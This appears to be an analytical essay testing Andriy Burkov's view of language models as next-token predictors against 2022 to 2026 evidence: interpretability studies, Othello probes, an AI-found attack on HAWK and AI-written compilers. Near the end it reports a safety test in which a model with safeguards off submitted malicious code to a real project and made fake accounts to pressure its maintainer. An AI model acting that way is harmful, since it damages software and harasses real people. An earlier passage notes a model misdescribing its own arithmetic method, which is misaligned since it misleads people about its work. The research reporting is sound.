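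Burkov's own use of these models also fits the weaker claim better. On Pondering AI, he described asking a model to prove a property of a new algorithm, finding the wrong assumption in its proof and asking it to try again. Sometimes the model never produces a working proof and the scientist has to write it, but he said that starting from something that doesn't work is often still better than starting from nothing.

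Burkov recommends that writers ask a model what their text is missing, and compares having a chatbot to being able to call a professor when stuck. He insists that experts benefit most because they can spot the mistakes. These views don't require him to believe that models reason reliably, but a tool that could only return what was already in its training data would be a poor choice for checking a new argument.

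## How the claim fared against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Burkov maintained his view during 2025. In May, *Who is Andriy Burkov?* (Boissinot, 2025) quoted him as saying that "AGI today is no nearer to us than it was two years ago". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In a June interview, Leanpub's *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book & Course* (2025), he again called the excitement about AGI premature. On Pondering AI, he repeated that models are limited to their training data.

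None of his known statements on reasoning, coding agents or AI-produced proofs dates from 2026, so it is unclear whether he has revised, narrowed or stood by the claim since that year's results. He may well have commented, since Boissinot counted about 59 posts a week on X alone. His weekly newsletter of links, *True Positive Weekly*, was still coming out in 2026. Reletter lists an issue with an item on coding agents, but the listing doesn't show what he thinks of them.

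Burkov's judgement that agents "won't fly" was reasonable when he made it in March 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December [2025] and basically work since", although he added that there were "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Karpathy is right, Burkov described the products of early 2025 accurately, but their faults were less permanent than he suggested.

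### Training objective and mechanism

In 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published a widely read reply to the "just a next-token predictor" argument, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to readers of an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper rather than to Burkov.

Alexander separates the process that shaped a system from what the system does once it exists. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a model is trained to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that it solves a maths problem by calculating which tokens tend to occur near each other.

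He then argues that people are predictors too. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts the next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because adding is the only reliable way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If learning by prediction ruled out thought, people could not think either.

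Neuroscientists still argue about how much of the brain predictive coding explains, and Alexander calls the analogy with language models close but not exact. His first point does not depend on that analogy, but it only rebuts a bad argument against reasoning in models. Finding out what a model does requires examining its internals.

Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, of how Claude predicts the line breaks in a page of text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line and how many will fit. It can't rely only on which words often come before a line break, because the same word can fall anywhere on a line. The researchers found that the model represents both character counts as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a method nobody programmed.

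The best answer on Burkov's side is that the training objective still shapes where a system fails. Alexander agrees that a system's strengths and weaknesses depend on the prediction tasks it was trained on, and he mentions a celibate monk as an example of a brain working far outside the conditions it evolved for.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The model was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule is the same in both cases. They later found that the reasoning model o1 did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

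This is stronger support for Burkov than most of his own examples, because the researchers predicted the weakness from the training objective before they tested for it. It also gives users something to check, since they can often tell that an answer would be unusual text without knowing anything about the training data.

### Board positions inside a model

People often extend arguments like Burkov's to the stronger claim that language models have no world model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this claim on a small scale using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them over.

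The researchers trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million randomly generated games. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no board or rules, and the network learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on those games was still only about 0.02%, so the network was not recalling games from its training data.

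Next they trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal numbers until the probe reported a changed board, for example one disc flipped from black to white. The model's predictions changed to match the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average, its predictions contained 0.12 errors relative to that board, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

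Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a simpler way to change the model's internal record of the board. The model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Once they knew this, they could flip a disc in that record by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state.

These experiments show that next-token prediction can produce an internal representation of a board, and that the model uses it. Othello has exact rules and a small board, and the network was trained only on Othello, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot represents the inside of a tractor.

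### Choosing the rhyme first

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute network that imitates the model but whose parts are easier to interpret. Many of these parts, called features, become active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. The researchers could then trace how some features affect others.

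The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". In tests on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

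Burkov explained hallucinated summaries by saying that when a model starts writing, "it doesn't know where it will end". That is wrong for these couplets, because the model had candidates for the last word and wrote the earlier words to lead to one of them. This is also a small counterexample to his statement that models cannot plan, though planning one line of verse is much simpler than providing for future generations.

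The method has serious limits. The substitute network only approximates the real one, and the researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The same paper contains a result that Burkov could use. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. This method also works for sums the model has never seen. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. It was probably imitating text about how people add.

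### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Other models make good predictions from a poor representation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave a valid route between two points in Manhattan.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the street map that these directions implied. The result included streets that don't exist, some running at impossible angles or passing over other streets. A driver with a correct map would go around a closed street, but according to Vafa, closing just 1% of the streets cut the accuracy of the directions from nearly 100% to 67%.

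This is much like what Burkov expects from agents, which do well on familiar tasks and break down when something changes. But the results depended heavily on the training data. Networks trained on random journeys formed better maps than those trained on efficient ones, presumably because efficient drivers rarely have to recover from wrong turns. Vafa and colleagues also tested one Othello network trained on random games and another trained on championship games, and only the first had a coherent representation of the game.

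In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

Together, the experiments count against any general claim that next-token predictors have world models or that they lack them. A network can have a good model of a game and a bad model of a city, and its accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show whether its model is good.

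### Answers that nobody had

Research results from 2026 directly test Burkov's view that models can't give answers "no one else could think of".

An earlier episode shows why the test must be applied carefully. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, didn't know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". A good literature search is useful, but it is consistent with Burkov's description of language models.

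In 2026, Google DeepMind described a system that solves open Erdős problems by searching for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Backlist's *AI-driven formal proof search for open Erdős problems* (2026) reports a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The search runs without human help, but people still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

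The attack on HAWK is a clearer case. HAWK was a candidate American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, and experts had been reviewing it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, halving a scheme's security from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

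The model worked with one researcher, took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The researcher's involvement fits Burkov's advice that experts get the most out of these models. But the answer can't have been in the training data in any ordinary sense, because the experts reviewing HAWK didn't have it.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians could hope. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, so a solution could not plausibly have gone unnoticed in an old journal.

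How strongly the proof counts against Burkov depends on which steps the model supplied. A mathematician who supplied the central idea and used a model to fill in routine steps would be working much as Burkov recommends. If the model supplied the central idea, his statement about answers nobody else could think of is false. The HAWK attack already makes that statement very hard to defend.

### Low-level code

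Burkov predicted that models would fail to write drivers (programs that let an operating system control a device) for unusual hardware, assuming that such code is rarely online. But Linux's source code is public, and more than half of it is drivers. His prediction is more plausible for a device whose workings the manufacturer hasn't published.

In *Building a C Compiler With a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Without internet access, the copies wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor. The project cost about $20,000.

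Carlini wrote little of the compiler, but he designed the tests and set up the environment in which the agents worked. When they got stuck compiling Linux, he had them compile most of its files with GCC, an established compiler, so that they could find which of the remaining files caused the fault. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and its output ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Adding new features often broke existing ones.

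By October 2026, the work had become more demanding. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project run with a partner called Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For a library used with RISC-V processors, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

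Anthropic compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, a much stronger property than the absence of memory errors. People also have to judge whether a proved property is the one they care about, but they don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because a conventional program checks the proof.

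Neither project involved a driver for an obscure device, so Burkov's exact bet is still unsettled. But his broader expectation that models would be poor at low-level code has not held up.

### Could these results be recombinations?

Burkov could reply that the models only combined methods that people had already published. This is probably true of much of the work, since compilers are a standard subject in computer science courses and attacks on signature schemes usually draw on earlier attacks.

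But recombination can be very hard. With only 1,000 known techniques, there are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, ways to apply five of them in order. Nearly all of these are useless, so a system that finds a useful one needs some way to tell which steps are promising. Mathematicians also build most new proofs from known techniques, and nobody concludes that they don't reason.

The defence also needs some limit, or it will fit every possible result. The other side has the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) criticises enthusiasts for dismissing evidence of unreliable reasoning as "jagged intelligence", which the writer paraphrases as "when it works, it works".

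Researchers could test the defence by repeating the Othello experiment with language models. They would remove a technique from the training data, train a model on the rest and see whether it rediscovers the technique. This would be expensive, and removing every trace of the technique would be hard. A cheaper option is to use models with public training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and search that data for the steps of a new proof. However, these models are much weaker than the ones behind the results of 2026.

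Specialists could also judge the results themselves. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game in which experts at first took its 37th move for a mistake. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, said at the end of 2025 that language models had not yet produced anything like that move, but that reinforcement learning might enable them to. If cryptographers said they would have rejected a key step of the HAWK attack as pointless, it would be hard to call the attack a routine combination of their own methods.

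### Alarming claims and actual harm

Burkov thinks much of the alarm about AI has no basis. On Pondering AI, he discussed predictions by chief executives and venture capitalists about which professions AI will replace, and said they "just made them up". In another interview in 2025, he objected to people who frighten the public with claims they can't support. He was talking about exaggerated claims of what AI can do, and he isn't known to have responded to research specifically on AI's risks.

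His views on agents bear on those risks. Some arguments that AI could take over assume a system that pursues its own goals over months or years, and those arguments would be much weaker if models could not plan. But to cause harm, a system needs only access to something important and a tendency to take harmful actions, whatever produces that tendency. Burkov makes a similar point about business when he warns that putting an unreliable agent online could be "a catastrophe".

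In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted and that, in replays, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

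It makes no difference to the maintainer whether the model worked out this strategy or imitated accounts of similar attacks, but it may matter to the developers who have to prevent a repeat. Changing the training data might help if the model was imitating, but a model that can work out such a strategy for itself may find another one.
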